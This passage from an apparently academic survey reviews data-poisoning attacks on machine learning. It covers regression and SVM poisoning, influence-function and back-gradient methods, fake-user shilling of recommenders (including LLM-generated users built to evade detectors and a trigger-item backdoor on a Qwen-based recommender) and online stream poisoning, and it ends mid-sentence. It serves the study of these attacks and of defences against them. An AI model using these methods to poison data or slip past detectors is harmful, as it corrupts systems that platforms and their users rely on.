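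In Mei and Zhu's SVM experiment, the training set described 1,600 wines by 11 measurements and labelled each one good or poor. The attacker wanted the model to rely on alcohol content alone and could alter every measurement of every wine, but no labels. The optimised attack reached the target with an effort of 370. A simpler method, which moved each wine to the nearest point that fitted the target model, needed 515. The optimised attack drastically raised the recorded alcohol of the good wines, so their unchanged labels were paired with false measurements and could no longer be assumed correct. Mei and Zhu suggest that an analyst could notice such changes if told where to look.

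They also attacked an ordinary regression line fitted to the number of days per year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, from 1900 to 2000. The line falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend by changing the recorded numbers. The problem has an exact solution, so the attacker does not need gradient ascent. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the attacker should adjust nearly every year a little. For a slope of exactly −0.1, the changes grow from zero in 1950 to five days at either end of the record. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker should alter just one year at the end of the record, adding about 172 days of ice, which would be hard to overlook. Both attacks flatten the line completely. The best choice depends heavily on how the attacker measures effort.

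Mei and Zhu still relied on gradients, which can get stuck. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, found a way to approach a target model without them. Their attacker starts with no poisoned samples and repeats two steps. The attacker trains a model θₜ on the clean data and the poisoned samples so far, then adds the sample (x, y) that maximises

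ℓ(θₜ; x, y) − ℓ(θ†; x, y)

where ℓ is the loss on one sample. This is the sample on which the current model does worst compared with the target, so training on it favours the target. Suya and colleagues prove that after T samples the largest remaining difference in loss is of order (log T)/T at most. The proof requires a convex loss, a suitable penalty on the parameters and a target that some training set could actually produce.

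They also derive a minimum number of poisoned samples. Leaving out the penalty, the attacker needs at least

[L(θ†; D) − L(θ; D)] / max over (x, y) of [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ†; x, y)]

for every rival model θ that fits the clean data better than the target does. The numerator is the target's disadvantage on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one sample can do to make up for it. With fewer samples, the learner would prefer the rival. In the ridge example, suppose the attacker wants a slope of 0.5 and can only use samples with y = 0 and x no greater than 2. The bound comes to 2.5, so two samples can't be enough. Three at (2, 0) lower the slope to 0.45.

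One experiment used 15,682 training records from a census of people with low and high incomes. The attacker wanted an SVM to classify one cluster of low earners as high earners. Adding 1,866 poisoned samples, or 10.6 percent of the combined training set, reduced accuracy on the cluster from 100 to 0.5 percent. Any attack would need at least 1,667 samples to produce that model, so this one was close to optimal. The strongest earlier method, the KKT attack, left accuracy at 15.4 percent with the same number of samples. The two methods did about equally well in indiscriminate attacks on SVMs. The new attack had more room for improvement on some datasets. For one target model on the digits 1 and 7, it used 1,737 samples, while the lower bound was 874.

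The attacker has to retrain once per poisoned sample. Adding two copies of each sample roughly halved the time on the digits, and the success rate fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. The attacker also has to know the full training set and be able to choose any input with any label. The proof guarantees only that the attack approaches its target. Suya and colleagues took their targets from an existing heuristic, and these may not have been the most damaging ones.

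### Gradients for larger models

Inverting the Hessian takes most of the time and memory needed to compute the implicit gradient. For a model with p parameters, the time grows as p³ and the memory as p². A small neural network with 450,000 parameters has a Hessian with about 200 billion entries, which take up about 800 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoid storing the matrix H. The attacker only needs the vector v that solves Hv = ∇θA, which iterative methods can find by multiplying H by a series of trial vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient, and the same v can be used for every training sample.

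Koh and Liang arrived at this through influence functions, which statisticians developed to measure how much a fitted model depends on each data point. Increasing the weight of a sample z in the training loss from zero to one changes the parameters by approximately

−H⁻¹ ∇θ ℓ(z, θ*)

where both factors come from the model as it was before the change. For the ridge example and the sample (1, 0), H is 10 and the gradient is 1, so the estimated slope is 0.900. Retraining gives 0.909. For (2, 0) the estimate is 0.600 and the true value 0.714, while for (10, 0) the estimate is −9 and the true value 0.091. The formula overlooks that a distant sample also stiffens the regression by adding x² to the denominator.

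An attacker can work out how to alter an existing training image by differentiating the influence with respect to the image's pixels. Koh and Liang show that for continuous inputs this is the same gradient that Biggio and colleagues and Mei and Zhu had derived from the KKT conditions. They used this gradient to attack a network that distinguishes dogs from fish, trained on 1,800 images. For each of the 591 test images, out of 600, that the network classified correctly, they tried to cause an error by altering a single training image without changing its label, retraining after each of 100 steps. They succeeded for 335 test images, or 57 percent, at a poisoning rate of 0.056 percent. When they altered two training images, they succeeded for 77 percent of the test images, and when they altered ten, they succeeded for all but one.

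The labels in this attack are correct in the loose sense. The changes were too small to alter any image's 8-bit pixel values, so no viewer could notice them, but saving the images in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase the attack. The attacker also had the exact test image and knew the entire training set. The network was deep, but the learner trained only its last layer, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, a convex problem.

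Muñoz-González and colleagues wanted to attack networks that train all their layers. They pointed out that the implicit gradient is accurate only if training has come very close to a minimum, which is rarely true of large networks. Their alternative, back-gradient optimisation, treats training as a fixed number T of gradient-descent steps:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇θ L(x, θₜ)

where η is the step size. The attacker applies the chain rule through these steps from the last to the first and adds up the effect of x at each one. This requires the parameters at every step, which would fill a great deal of memory, so the attacker recomputes them by running the descent backward. The learner has to update its parameters smoothly enough for this to work. The time needed grows in proportion to T, and T can be smaller than full training would take. In the ridge example at (1, 0), starting from a slope of 0 with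 η = 0.05, five steps give a gradient of −0.144. Ten steps give −0.165, the same as the exact value to three decimals.

They tested the attack on a spam filter with 100 training emails, starting from copies of training emails with flipped labels. When the attacker controlled 15 percent of the training data, the error of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30 percent and that of a small neural network to 25 percent. They also tried to make a linear digit classifier with 1,000 training images mistake 8s for 3s. Adding 40 poisoned images raised the share of misclassified 8s from about 20 to 50 percent, and most of those were classified as 3s.

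Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, extended this approach to models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps. Their algorithm, REPLAY, computes the exact gradient by saving a few intermediate states of the model and rerunning stretches of training whenever it needs a state in between. For 1,000 training steps, one version stores on the order of 30 states at a time and takes about as much computation as four training runs per gradient. In an indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 92 to 78 percent. The best earlier attack had only lowered it to 91 percent. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues had considered it unclear whether indiscriminate attacks could seriously damage deep networks in practice, and this result makes the threat considerably more credible.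 But REPLAY depends on repeatable training, so the attacker has to compute the gradient for a run in which the order of the samples and every random choice are fixed, and the victim's run will normally differ from it.

### When the gradient misleads

A neural network's training loss is not convex and can have many minima. Retraining can end up in a different one from before, which the implicit gradient doesn't take into account. Training may also stop before it reaches a minimum. Koh and Liang added a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian so that they could still invert it in such cases. They then predicted how removing single training images would affect a digit classifier that hadn't finished training, and the predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.86. That is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it starting from its existing parameters.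 The test therefore provides little evidence about a victim who trains a new model from scratch.

Engstrom and colleagues found that even exact gradients of standard training procedures were often infinite and generally no help in optimisation. A tiny change in the data can alter the outcome so abruptly that the gradient at one point doesn't predict what happens a short distance away. They therefore modified the training procedure so that it responded more smoothly to changes in the data before using the gradients. Other attacks on neural networks avoid differentiating through the full training run, for example by gradient matching, which searches for samples that push the parameters in the direction the attacker wants.

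Sharp corners in the loss cause errors in influence estimates even when training is convex. The SVM's hinge loss is zero up to a point and then rises in a straight line, so its second derivative doesn't show how close a sample is to the corner. When Koh and Liang applied influence functions directly to an SVM, the estimated effect of removing a sample was far too large. When they used a slightly rounded version of the loss, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects rose to 0.95.

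Influence estimates also become less accurate when the attacker adds many samples. In the ridge example, adding m copies of (1, 0) gives a slope of 10/(10 + m), but the influence estimate is 1 − m/10. The difference is negligible for one copy. With five copies, the true slope is 0.667 and the estimate is 0.5, and with ten, the true slope is 0.5 and the estimate is zero. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) describe the same problem for removing groups of training samples and propose a second-order correction, which improved the estimates for linear models. In the ridge example, a second-order term raises the estimate for five copies to 0.75, which halves the error. For ten copies, it raises the estimate to 1, which is the slope without any poisoning.

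Retraining after each sample avoids this error but doesn't guarantee the best combination, because a sample that does the most damage alone may add little to the samples already there. Biggio and colleagues optimised their samples one after another and left the joint problem to future work. In some experiments, Muñoz-González and colleagues went over the whole set repeatedly, adjusting one sample at a time while holding the others fixed. This doesn't guarantee the best set either, but a cruder search may be good enough. Cinà and colleagues report that a simple heuristic with fewer variables did noticeable damage to linear classifiers with less computation than gradient methods.

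All these calculations depend on the clean data. An attacker who computes the effect of (2, 0) from a surrogate set with the totals used so far expects a slope of 0.714. If the victim's set is a hundred times larger, with the same slope, the sample lowers it only to 0.996, though the attacker still predicts the direction of the change correctly. With many parameters, a surrogate set can also misrepresent which directions the clean data leave unconstrained, and the sample may then push the model in a harmless direction. The attacker's validation set overstates the damage because the attacker chose the sample for its effect on those examples, so experiments should measure the damage on separate test data.

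An attack can fail if the attacker doesn't know the learner, even if they have the right data. Muñoz-González and colleagues computed poisoned samples for one learner and used them on another with the same training set. Samples computed for one linear classifier worked almost as well on a different linear classifier and did some harm to a small neural network. The researchers also tested a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with 1,000 training images and 10 poisoned ones. Samples computed for this network raised its error only slightly, and the increase wasn't significant, while the same number raised a linear classifier's error from 2 to 4.3 percent. Samples computed for the linear classifier had no effect on the convolutional network.

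## Invented users in a recommender's ratings

Online shops and film sites train recommender systems on their customers' ratings, so sellers have a reason to open accounts and add their own ratings. Early attackers used rules of thumb, such as giving their own product top marks and a few random products average ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, instead computed the ratings with an implicit gradient. They also looked for ways to make invented users resemble real ones, a problem that most work on optimised poisoning had not addressed.

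### Filling in a table of ratings

The training set is a table M with a row for each of m users and a column for each of n items. Most of its cells are empty, and the recommender has to predict what belongs in them. Matrix factorisation describes each user i by a short list of numbers uᵢ, called factors, and each item j by a list vⱼ of the same length. The predicted rating is uᵢ·vⱼ. With one factor per list, a film's factor might reflect how much action it contains and a user's factor how much they enjoy action, although training finds the numbers without any such descriptions. It minimises

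Σ over observed ratings of (Mᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)² + λ(Σᵢ‖uᵢ‖² + Σⱼ‖vⱼ‖²)

Alternating minimisation solves this by holding the items' factors fixed while it fits the users', then the other way round, until the numbers settle. Each half consists of ridge regressions. With a single factor, the solution for an item is

vⱼ = Σᵢ uᵢMᵢⱼ / (Σᵢ uᵢ² + λ)

A film's factor is the ridge slope from the previous section, with users' factors as the inputs and their ratings as the labels. Suppose ratings run from −2 to 2, and a film's real ratings make the numerator and denominator both 10, so its factor is 1. If an invented user with a factor of 2 rates the film −2, the film's factor drops to (10 − 4)/(10 + 4) = 0.43, and so does its predicted rating for real users with a factor of 1. For users with the opposite taste, whose factor is −1, the predicted rating rises from −1 to −0.43.

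An invented user with a factor of 1 would have lowered the film's factor only to 0.73. The attacker therefore wants invented users with extreme factors but can't set those factors directly, because training derives them from everything the user has rated. A user who gives a 2 to many films with a factor of 1 ends up with a factor close to 2. The ratings of these other films, known as filler items, help determine how much influence the target film's rating has.

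### The attack model and its three objectives

Li and colleagues' attacker adds αm invented users. Each may rate at most B items, with ratings between −Λ and Λ. The attacker knows the learning algorithm, its settings and every real rating, and adds all the invented users before a single round of training, so the attack fits the batch definition closely. Unlike the attacks on classifiers, it targets predictions for real users who are already in the training set, so there are no new test inputs.

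Let M̄ be the recommender's predictions without the attack and M̂ its predictions after it. The attacker maximises one of three objectives:

- Availability: R_av = Σ over unrated (i, j) of (M̂ᵢⱼ − M̄ᵢⱼ)²
- Integrity: R_in = Σᵢ Σ over j in J₀ of w(j)M̂ᵢⱼ
- Hybrid: R = μ₁R_av + μ₂R_in

The availability objective counts any change in the predictions as damage, even one that brings them closer to users' real tastes. In the integrity objective, J₀ is the set of items the attacker cares about, and a positive weight w(j) promotes item j while a negative one demotes it.

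The hybrid objective lets an attacker demote a film and disrupt the whole system at the same time. It also allows a negative μ₁. With μ₁ = −1 and μ₂ = 1, the attacker promotes the film, but the objective penalizes every other change in the predictions. Li and colleagues call this leaving a "light trace", since an operator is less likely to investigate if the other recommendations look the same as before.

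### The gradient and what it leaves out

The basic attack is projected gradient ascent (PGA):

1. The attacker picks B items at random for each invented user and gives them random ratings.
2. The attacker trains the recommender on the real and invented ratings together.
3. The attacker computes how the objective changes with each invented rating.
4. The attacker moves every rating a small step in the direction that raises the objective and cuts off any that exceed ±Λ.
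5. The attacker returns to step 2 until the ratings settle.

Step 3 uses the conditions that hold at the end of training. For an invented user with factors ũᵢ who rates item j, they give

∂vⱼ/∂M̃ᵢⱼ = (λI + Σ uuᵀ)⁻¹ ũᵢ

where M̃ᵢⱼ is the invented rating, I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over everyone who rated the item. In the example this is 2/14, so raising the invented rating by 0.1 raises the film's factor by 0.014.

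The formula holds all users' factors fixed. Li and colleagues set the derivative of the real users' factors to zero, although those factors depend on the items' factors, which the attack changes. They do compute how an invented user's own factors respond to a rating, but this derivative has no effect because the objective contains only real users' predictions. The gradient therefore includes only a rating's direct effect on the item it belongs to. In a pure integrity attack on one film, this makes the gradient zero for every filler rating, even though the example shows that filler ratings matter. Choosing items at random also weakens the attack. With 25 ratings per invented user and 27,000 films, fewer than one invented user in a thousand would rate the target film unless the attacker deliberately included it.

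Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, tested how much the missing terms matter. They trained the surrogate model by gradient descent and differentiated through the last tenth of the steps, much as back-gradient optimisation does. Their data were visits by 13,100 users to 14,000 places, to which they added 131 invented users. Against most of the recommenders they tried, the fuller gradient promoted the target places much more than Li and colleagues' version. But when the surrogate was a small neural network instead, differentiating through more steps mostly didn't help the attack transfer to other models.

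Li and colleagues also attacked nuclear norm minimisation, which fits the whole table of predictions X at once and penalises the sum of its singular values, favouring tables with few underlying factors. This problem is convex, but the penalty has sharp corners where it has no derivative. At each corner, the attacker uses a set of possible slopes instead, then adds a small ridge penalty because the resulting equations may have no solution or many. The attacker again treats the real users' factors as constant.

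### Making invented users look ordinary

Real people don't choose films at random. They mostly rate popular ones, so users whose ratings are spread evenly over the catalogue stand out. Li and colleagues' second attack starts from a statistical description of real users, the prior. It treats each invented rating of item j as a draw from a normal distribution with the mean ξⱼ and variance σⱼ² of that item's real ratings. The attacker then weights every possible set of invented users by exp(βR), which Li and colleagues call the likelihood. Together these give the probability

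p(M̃ | M) ∝ exp(−Σᵢⱼ (M̃ᵢⱼ − ξⱼ)²/2σⱼ² + βR)

The first term penalises unusual ratings and the second rewards damage. A rating two standard deviations from the item's mean lowers the exponent by 2, so it is worthwhile only if it raises βR by more than 2. A small β produces users who are hard to tell from real ones but do little harm, while a large β produces users who do more harm but are easier to spot.

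The attacker can't sample from this distribution directly, because R depends on the outcome of training. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) does so approximately:

M̃ ← M̃ + (s/2)∇log p(M̃ | M) + ε

where s is the step size and ε is random noise with variance s. Without the noise, this would be gradient ascent toward the single most probable set of users. The noise makes it wander among probable sets, which also keeps the invented users from becoming too alike. At the end, the attacker keeps the B ratings furthest from zero for each user and discards the rest, so this method, unlike PGA, also selects the items.

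The prior treats a user's ratings as independent. Real ratings are correlated, since someone who loves one horror film probably likes others, and matrix factorisation relies on these correlations. Invented users drawn from the prior can therefore give each film an ordinary rating but have an unusual combination of ratings. Li and colleagues suggest that defenders look for unusual correlations.

### The MovieLens experiments

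The attacks were tested on MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users, with the ratings shifted to run from −2 to 2. The tests on nuclear norm minimisation used only 1,000 users and 1,700 films because that method takes more computation. Availability attacks were measured by the root mean square difference between the clean and poisoned predictions, and integrity attacks by the average predicted rating of one film, chosen at random from those with an average of around 0.8 before the attack. The baseline was a uniform attack, which gives random ratings to random items.

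PGA changed the predictions most, SGLD slightly less, and both changed them more than the uniform attack did. When the attacker also wanted to demote the chosen film, the overall disruption was slightly smaller. An attacker who only wanted to demote the film lowered its average from 0.8 to about −0.3. When that attacker also tried to leave little trace, the average fell only to about −0.1, a drop roughly a fifth smaller. Results for nuclear norm minimisation were similar.

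The advantage over random ratings was smaller at small budgets. A reviewer for NIPS 2016, which published the work, noted that the optimised availability attacks barely differed from the uniform one until invented users reached 10 or even 15 percent. Ten percent of 138,000 users is 13,800 accounts. At 25 ratings each, they would supply 1.7 percent of all ratings, because the average real user in MovieLens has rated about 145 films. A poisoning rate for a recommender is therefore hard to interpret unless it is given as a share of either users or ratings.

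The same reviewer called the uniform attack a "strawman", arguing that anyone who wants to promote a film would at least rate that film. This objection seems right for the integrity attacks, where the comparison can't separate the benefit of the optimisation from that of rating the target. Other reviewers criticised the use of a single dataset and the assumption that the attacker knows every rating. After reading Li and colleagues' reply, the first reviewer accepted that a worst-case attack is worth studying.

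Li and colleagues used a paired t-test to check whether the items rated by the invented users differed from those rated by real users. The test detected a difference for PGA (p < 0.05) but not for SGLD with β = 0.6 (p > 0.7). They chose this β because p levelled off around 0.7 there and the attack lost little of its effect. Larger values of β did more damage but lowered p.

This is weak evidence that the users would escape detection. A high p-value means only that one test found no difference, and the attacker had tuned β on that same test. A paired t-test also measures only the average difference, so rating some films too often and others too rarely can cancel out. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, trained a classifier to separate invented from real users, and it worked well against PGA. It caught some of the invented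 users in their own attack but missed a large fraction.

### Plausible ratings in place of correct ones

A stop sign has a correct label even if nobody has written it down, but a rating reports someone's opinion, so only that person could say whether it is correct. An invented user has no opinion to report, so neither sense of "label-preserving" fully applies. The strict sense requires a real rule that determines the rating, and none exists. The loose sense applies only in that an operator who looks at the profile would believe that a person wrote it.

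Two real users can give the same film opposite ratings without either being wrong, so the guarantees for correctly labelled samples don't carry over to ratings. A plausibility requirement still restricts the attacker, but how much depends on the detector, and β represents the attacker's guess about that detector.

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off with a different attack. The invented users promote a trigger item, which is easy to promote, and also interact with the target item, so that the recommender learns to associate the two. The paper tested a detector that looks for unusual pairs of items, and measured it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random invented user as more suspicious than a random real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When every invented user had both items, the target reached the top 20 recommendations of 0.74 percent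 of the targeted users, and the AUC was 0.72. When only 30 percent of the invented users had both, the figures were 0.40 percent and 0.61. At 50 percent, however, the attack was weaker than at 100 percent and no harder to detect.

Mao and colleagues also tried an established detector that spreads suspicion from one user to another through the items they share. Its AUC never exceeded 0.22, which they present as a failure to flag the invented users. But an AUC that far below 0.5 means the detector consistently ranked the invented users as less suspicious than real people. A defender who reversed the ranking would get an AUC of at least 0.78.

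### Later attacks: better objectives, fewer accounts

Li and colleagues tried to change predicted ratings, but users see only a short list of recommendations. Raising a film's prediction from 2 to 3 stars for everyone won't get it onto the list if that takes 4.5 stars. Fang and colleagues therefore optimised the hit ratio, the share of real users whose list contains the target item. They also concentrated on the real users with the most influence on the target's predictions. On data from the review site Yelp, adding invented users equal to 0.5 percent of the real ones put a random target on 150 times as many users' lists. The attack still worked when the attacker had only some of the ratings or didn't know the recommender's parameters.

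Judged by hit ratio, PGA looks no better overall than simpler attacks. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) compares several attacks on a neural recommender trained on data from 6,040 MovieLens users, with 302 invented users (5 percent of that number) added. Without an attack, 0.17 percent of users saw a randomly chosen target item in their top ten. PGA raised this to 0.60 percent, random filler items to 0.69 percent, and a mixture of random and popular items to 0.80 percent. An attack designed for the neural model reached 0.99 percent. On a smaller MovieLens set, PGA did slightly better than the two simple methods. Li and colleagues designed PGA for a different model and goal, and it may still work well for those. The results show that an optimised attack can lose its advantage when the attacker optimises for the wrong learner or objective.

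Some recommenders suggest what a user's nearest neighbours liked. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports that these systems are quite robust if they measure similarity by Euclidean distance. Invented users designed for neighbourhood systems also worked against neural and factorisation models.

Mao and colleagues reduced the number of invented accounts furthest. In their main experiment on Amazon book data, ten invented users, or 0.1 percent, put the target in the top 20 for 1.14 percent of a group with similar tastes, and five did so for 0.38 percent. Tang and colleagues' attack scored zero with both budgets. The absolute effect is small, since all the percentages for this experiment are multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that ten accounts reached about twelve people. The comparison is also unstable, because Tang and colleagues' attack scored zero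 against randomly chosen users in one experiment and 0.31 percent in another with the same data, recommender and budget. Mao and colleagues caution that a real platform would add obstacles such as registration limits and bot checks.

### Language models on both sides

Li and colleagues' attacker needs the real ratings to know what an ordinary user looks like. A language model can supply much of that knowledge. The attacker in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) never saw the table of ratings, but gave GPT-4o-mini a description of the target product and asked it to invent people who would like it. The model played each person, choosing other products from those the site displayed, rating them in character and writing reviews that mentioned features those products shared with the target.

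Adding users invented by a language model to a set of Amazon book ratings, equal to 5 percent of the 3,441 real users, put the target in the top ten for 18.9 percent of users of a factorisation model. Invented users with random filler items achieved 10.0 percent. The best rule of thumb, which gives popular items top marks and random ones the lowest, also reached 18.9 percent and beat the language model on pet supplies. However, the language model's users were the hardest for two detectors to spot, so its main advantage seems to be plausibility. Gu and colleagues didn't compare it with PGA or any other optimised attack. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, also generate review text for invented users, and optimise the profiles to transfer between recommenders and avoid detection.

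Some recommenders are now language models that read a user's history as a sequence and generate the code of the next item piece by piece. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on one built on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Each invented history ends with a popular item, the trigger, followed by the target item. This is a backdoor attack, but the attacker doesn't need access to anyone's input at test time, because real customers buy the popular item on their own.

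On Amazon data for industrial products, the attacker added invented histories that made up 0.5 percent of the poisoned training set. Among users who had just bought the trigger, the share who saw the target in their top ten rose by 36.7 percentage points. The attacker only had to query the recommender and look at its lists to choose the items that come before the trigger. Most of the effect came from pairing the trigger with the target. When the histories made up 1 percent of the set, the gain was 52.4 points with chosen items before the pair, 43.3 with random items before the pair, and 0.1 with random items followed by the target alone. The choice of items mattered more at 0.5 percent, where random items before the pair gave 19.9 points instead of 36.7. The detector that spreads suspicion between users flagged at most 1.2 percent of the invented users when its threshold allowed it to flag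 1 percent of real ones, which is hardly better than picking users at random.

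## Poisoning data that arrive over time

Li and colleagues' attacker adds every invented user before a single round of training. On a real site, ratings keep arriving, so an attacker can add some, see how the recommendations change and then choose the next ones. This setting isn't always clearly distinct from batch poisoning. Zhang and colleagues' account of earlier batch attacks includes work on an SVM that learns from a stream and on a forecaster whose attacker never alters a training set.

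### A support vector machine that learns from a stream

A system that keeps training after its release learns from data that nobody has verified. Lagesse, Burkard and Perez, in *Securing Pervasive Systems Against Adversarial Machine Learning*, give the example of a smart home that learns its owner's habits. An attacker who manipulates its data could teach it to turn the oven on when the owner leaves for work.

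In *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams*, Burkard and Lagesse (2017) poison an SVM that trains on a data stream. According to Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, the attacker wants the final classifier to mislabel one input chosen in advance, which makes the attack targeted. Burkard and Lagesse write that nobody had examined poisoning in a data stream, or a targeted version of it. This can be true only of SVMs, if at all, because the earlier focused attack on SpamBayes was targeted, and Kloft and Laskov had already analysed a detector that updates after each input.

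Burkard and Lagesse also examined how the attack affects the metrics commonly used to evaluate models. A targeted attack can easily go unnoticed in these metrics. Suppose a filter classifies 950 of 1,000 test emails correctly, and an attack makes it block one more legitimate email. Its accuracy falls from 95 to 94.9 percent, or may not fall at all if the targeted email isn't in the test set. Burkard and Lagesse found no existing metric that could reveal an attack in progress, so they proposed a new one and compared it with those in use. A defender whose model learns from a stream can at least compare its successive versions, which isn't possible when a model is trained only once.

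Zhang and colleagues classify this work both as a batch attack on SVMs and as a heuristic attack by a "clairvoyant" attacker, who acts step by step but knows all the future data. The two descriptions overlap because an attacker who knows the whole stream can work out every poisoned sample in advance, as in a batch attack. But the learner still processes the samples one after another, and their order can change the result.

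### When the order of samples matters

A batch learner minimises a sum, which is the same in any order. The learner that Wang and Chaudhuri attack uses online gradient descent, which takes one step for each sample:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ; xₜ, yₜ)

Here w is the classifier's list of weights, ℓ is the loss (including any penalty on large weights), and ηₜ is the step size at time t.

The order of samples can matter even when a learner only estimates an average, moving its estimate a fraction ηₜ of the way toward the t-th sample. If ηₜ is always 0.01, then after 400 samples the last one contributes 1 percent of its value to the estimate and the first only 0.018 percent, so an attacker who can alter one sample should choose the last. If ηₜ is 0.25/t, the first contributes 6.1 percent and the last 0.06 percent, so the attacker should choose the first. If ηₜ is 1/t, the estimate is the ordinary average,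 and the altered sample's position makes no difference.

Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows the entire stream, including its order, as well as the learner's settings and any defence. The attacker may alter at most K samples and has to keep each input within a fixed range. The weights at the end of the stream don't generally minimise any total loss, so the attacker can't use the implicit gradient from batch attacks. Instead, the attacker applies the chain rule through every later step:

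∂F/∂xᵢ = ∂F/∂w_T · ∂w_T/∂w_T₋₁ · … · ∂wᵢ₊₂/∂wᵢ₊₁ · ∂wᵢ₊₁/∂xᵢ

where F measures how well the final weights w_T serve the attacker. Back-gradient optimisation uses the same idea against batch learners. There, the order of the steps is a detail of training that the attacker may have to guess, but here it is the order in which the data arrive.

In what Wang and Chaudhuri call the semi-online setting, only the final model matters to the attacker. In the fully online setting, the learner uses its model throughout, so the attacker adds up the damage at every step. (*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) later narrowed the second term to attackers who know only the stream so far and can add samples only at positions fixed beforehand.)

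The attacker still has to decide which samples to alter. Wang and Chaudhuri tested three methods. The first repeatedly alters the sample with the largest gradient, and the second looks for the best run of consecutive samples. The third alters a group at the start to teach the model the wrong classifier, then others at regular intervals to reinforce it. The first two generally worked best against the final model, and the third against the whole series of models. In experiments with streams of 400 samples, the positions that the first two methods chose matched the averaging example. To damage the final model, they altered samples near the end of the stream when the step size was constant or shrank slowly, and near the start when it shrank in proportion to 1/t.

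These attacks did more damage than flipping labels or placing samples computed with Biggio and colleagues' batch method at random positions. The second comparison probably overstates the value of knowing the order, since the batch method was designed to add samples to an SVM's training set and here it had to replace samples in a stream. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that learners avoid relying heavily on a few samples, for example by averaging the weights over the latter half of the stream, but they didn't test this.

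None of their gradient attacks changes a label, although the original labels may no longer be correct for the altered inputs. Their linear classifier makes exactly the same update for an input x with the label +1 as for −x with the label −1, so an attacker who can replace the input freely gains nothing from also controlling the label.

### Acting without knowing what comes next

Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows the learner's update rule but sees each sample only when it arrives. At time t, the attacker observes the current model θₜ and the new sample zₜ, and replaces the sample with aₜ. The learner then updates:

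θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ)

Each step has a cost,

g(θₜ, zₜ, aₜ) = λ g_nef(θₜ) + g_per(zₜ, aₜ)

where g_nef measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, g_per measures the size of the alteration and λ sets the balance. The attacker minimises the expected sum of γᵗg over time, with γ slightly below 1 so that later costs count for less. This is a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics that engineers use to steer a machine or a chemical plant toward a desired state with as little effort as possible. Here the attacker steers the learner.

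An exact solution requires the distribution of future samples, which the attacker doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues therefore use model predictive control. The attacker simulates future samples by drawing from those seen so far, plans the best alterations for the next h steps and carries out only the first. The attacker plans again after the learner updates and a new sample arrives. As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues train a policy before the attack with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that doesn't require the formula for the learner's update rule.

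In one experiment, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers, around −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2 and would normally have moved inward, but the attacker wanted to push them outward to −3 and +3. After 500 samples, the total costs were:

- no attack: 3,643
- a greedy attacker, who minimises only the current step's cost: 3,372
- an attacker who plans 100 steps ahead: 1,265
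- an attacker with a policy learned in advance: 1,267
- an attacker who knows the whole stream: 1,256

The attacker who knows the stream can choose all 500 alterations before the first sample arrives, so this case is the closest to batch poisoning. The planning attacker lacked that knowledge but still achieved 99.6 percent of that attacker's reduction in cost, partly because every sample came from the same distribution, so the future it imagined was much like the real one. Planning would be harder if the distribution changed over time. All the attackers could alter every sample, a poisoning rate of up to 100 percent, and were limited only by the cost of each alteration.

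The greedy attacker did badly because this learner moves a centre at most 1 percent of the way toward each new sample. Altering one sample has little immediate effect, so the greedy attacker shifts each sample by only about a tenth of the centre's distance from the target. But the centre's movement persists for many steps. The planning attacker accounts for this by making large alterations early, and then needs only small ones to hold the centres in place.

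On ten real datasets, the planning attacker matched the one who knew the stream on all seven where it could look 80 steps ahead. On the other three, a limit of 24 hours of computation for 300 alterations allowed only 20 steps, and the learned policy did better. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the attacker's extra cost from misjudging the distribution is at most

γCε/(1 − γ)²

where C is the highest possible cost of one step and ε measures the difference between the estimated and the real distribution, on a scale from 0 to 2. At γ = 0.99, which they used in the experiments, this limit is higher than the largest possible total cost unless ε is below about 0.01. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the theorem that the attacker can do without knowledge of the future.

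*Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) reports that greedy attacks can be extremely efficient, especially when the data arrive in small batches. It also proves that the accuracy of simple linear learners drops abruptly once the attack exceeds a critical strength. How well a greedy attack works probably depends on how far one alteration immediately moves the model, relative to the effort it takes the attacker.

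### Changing what a forecaster observes

Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, also use optimal control, but their attacker targets a model whose weights are fixed before the attack begins. The model is an autoregressive forecaster, which predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of recent values, plus a constant. The attacker changes the series itself, as a trader might buy a commodity to raise the price that a forecaster uses.

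In the linear case, the series follows the state equation

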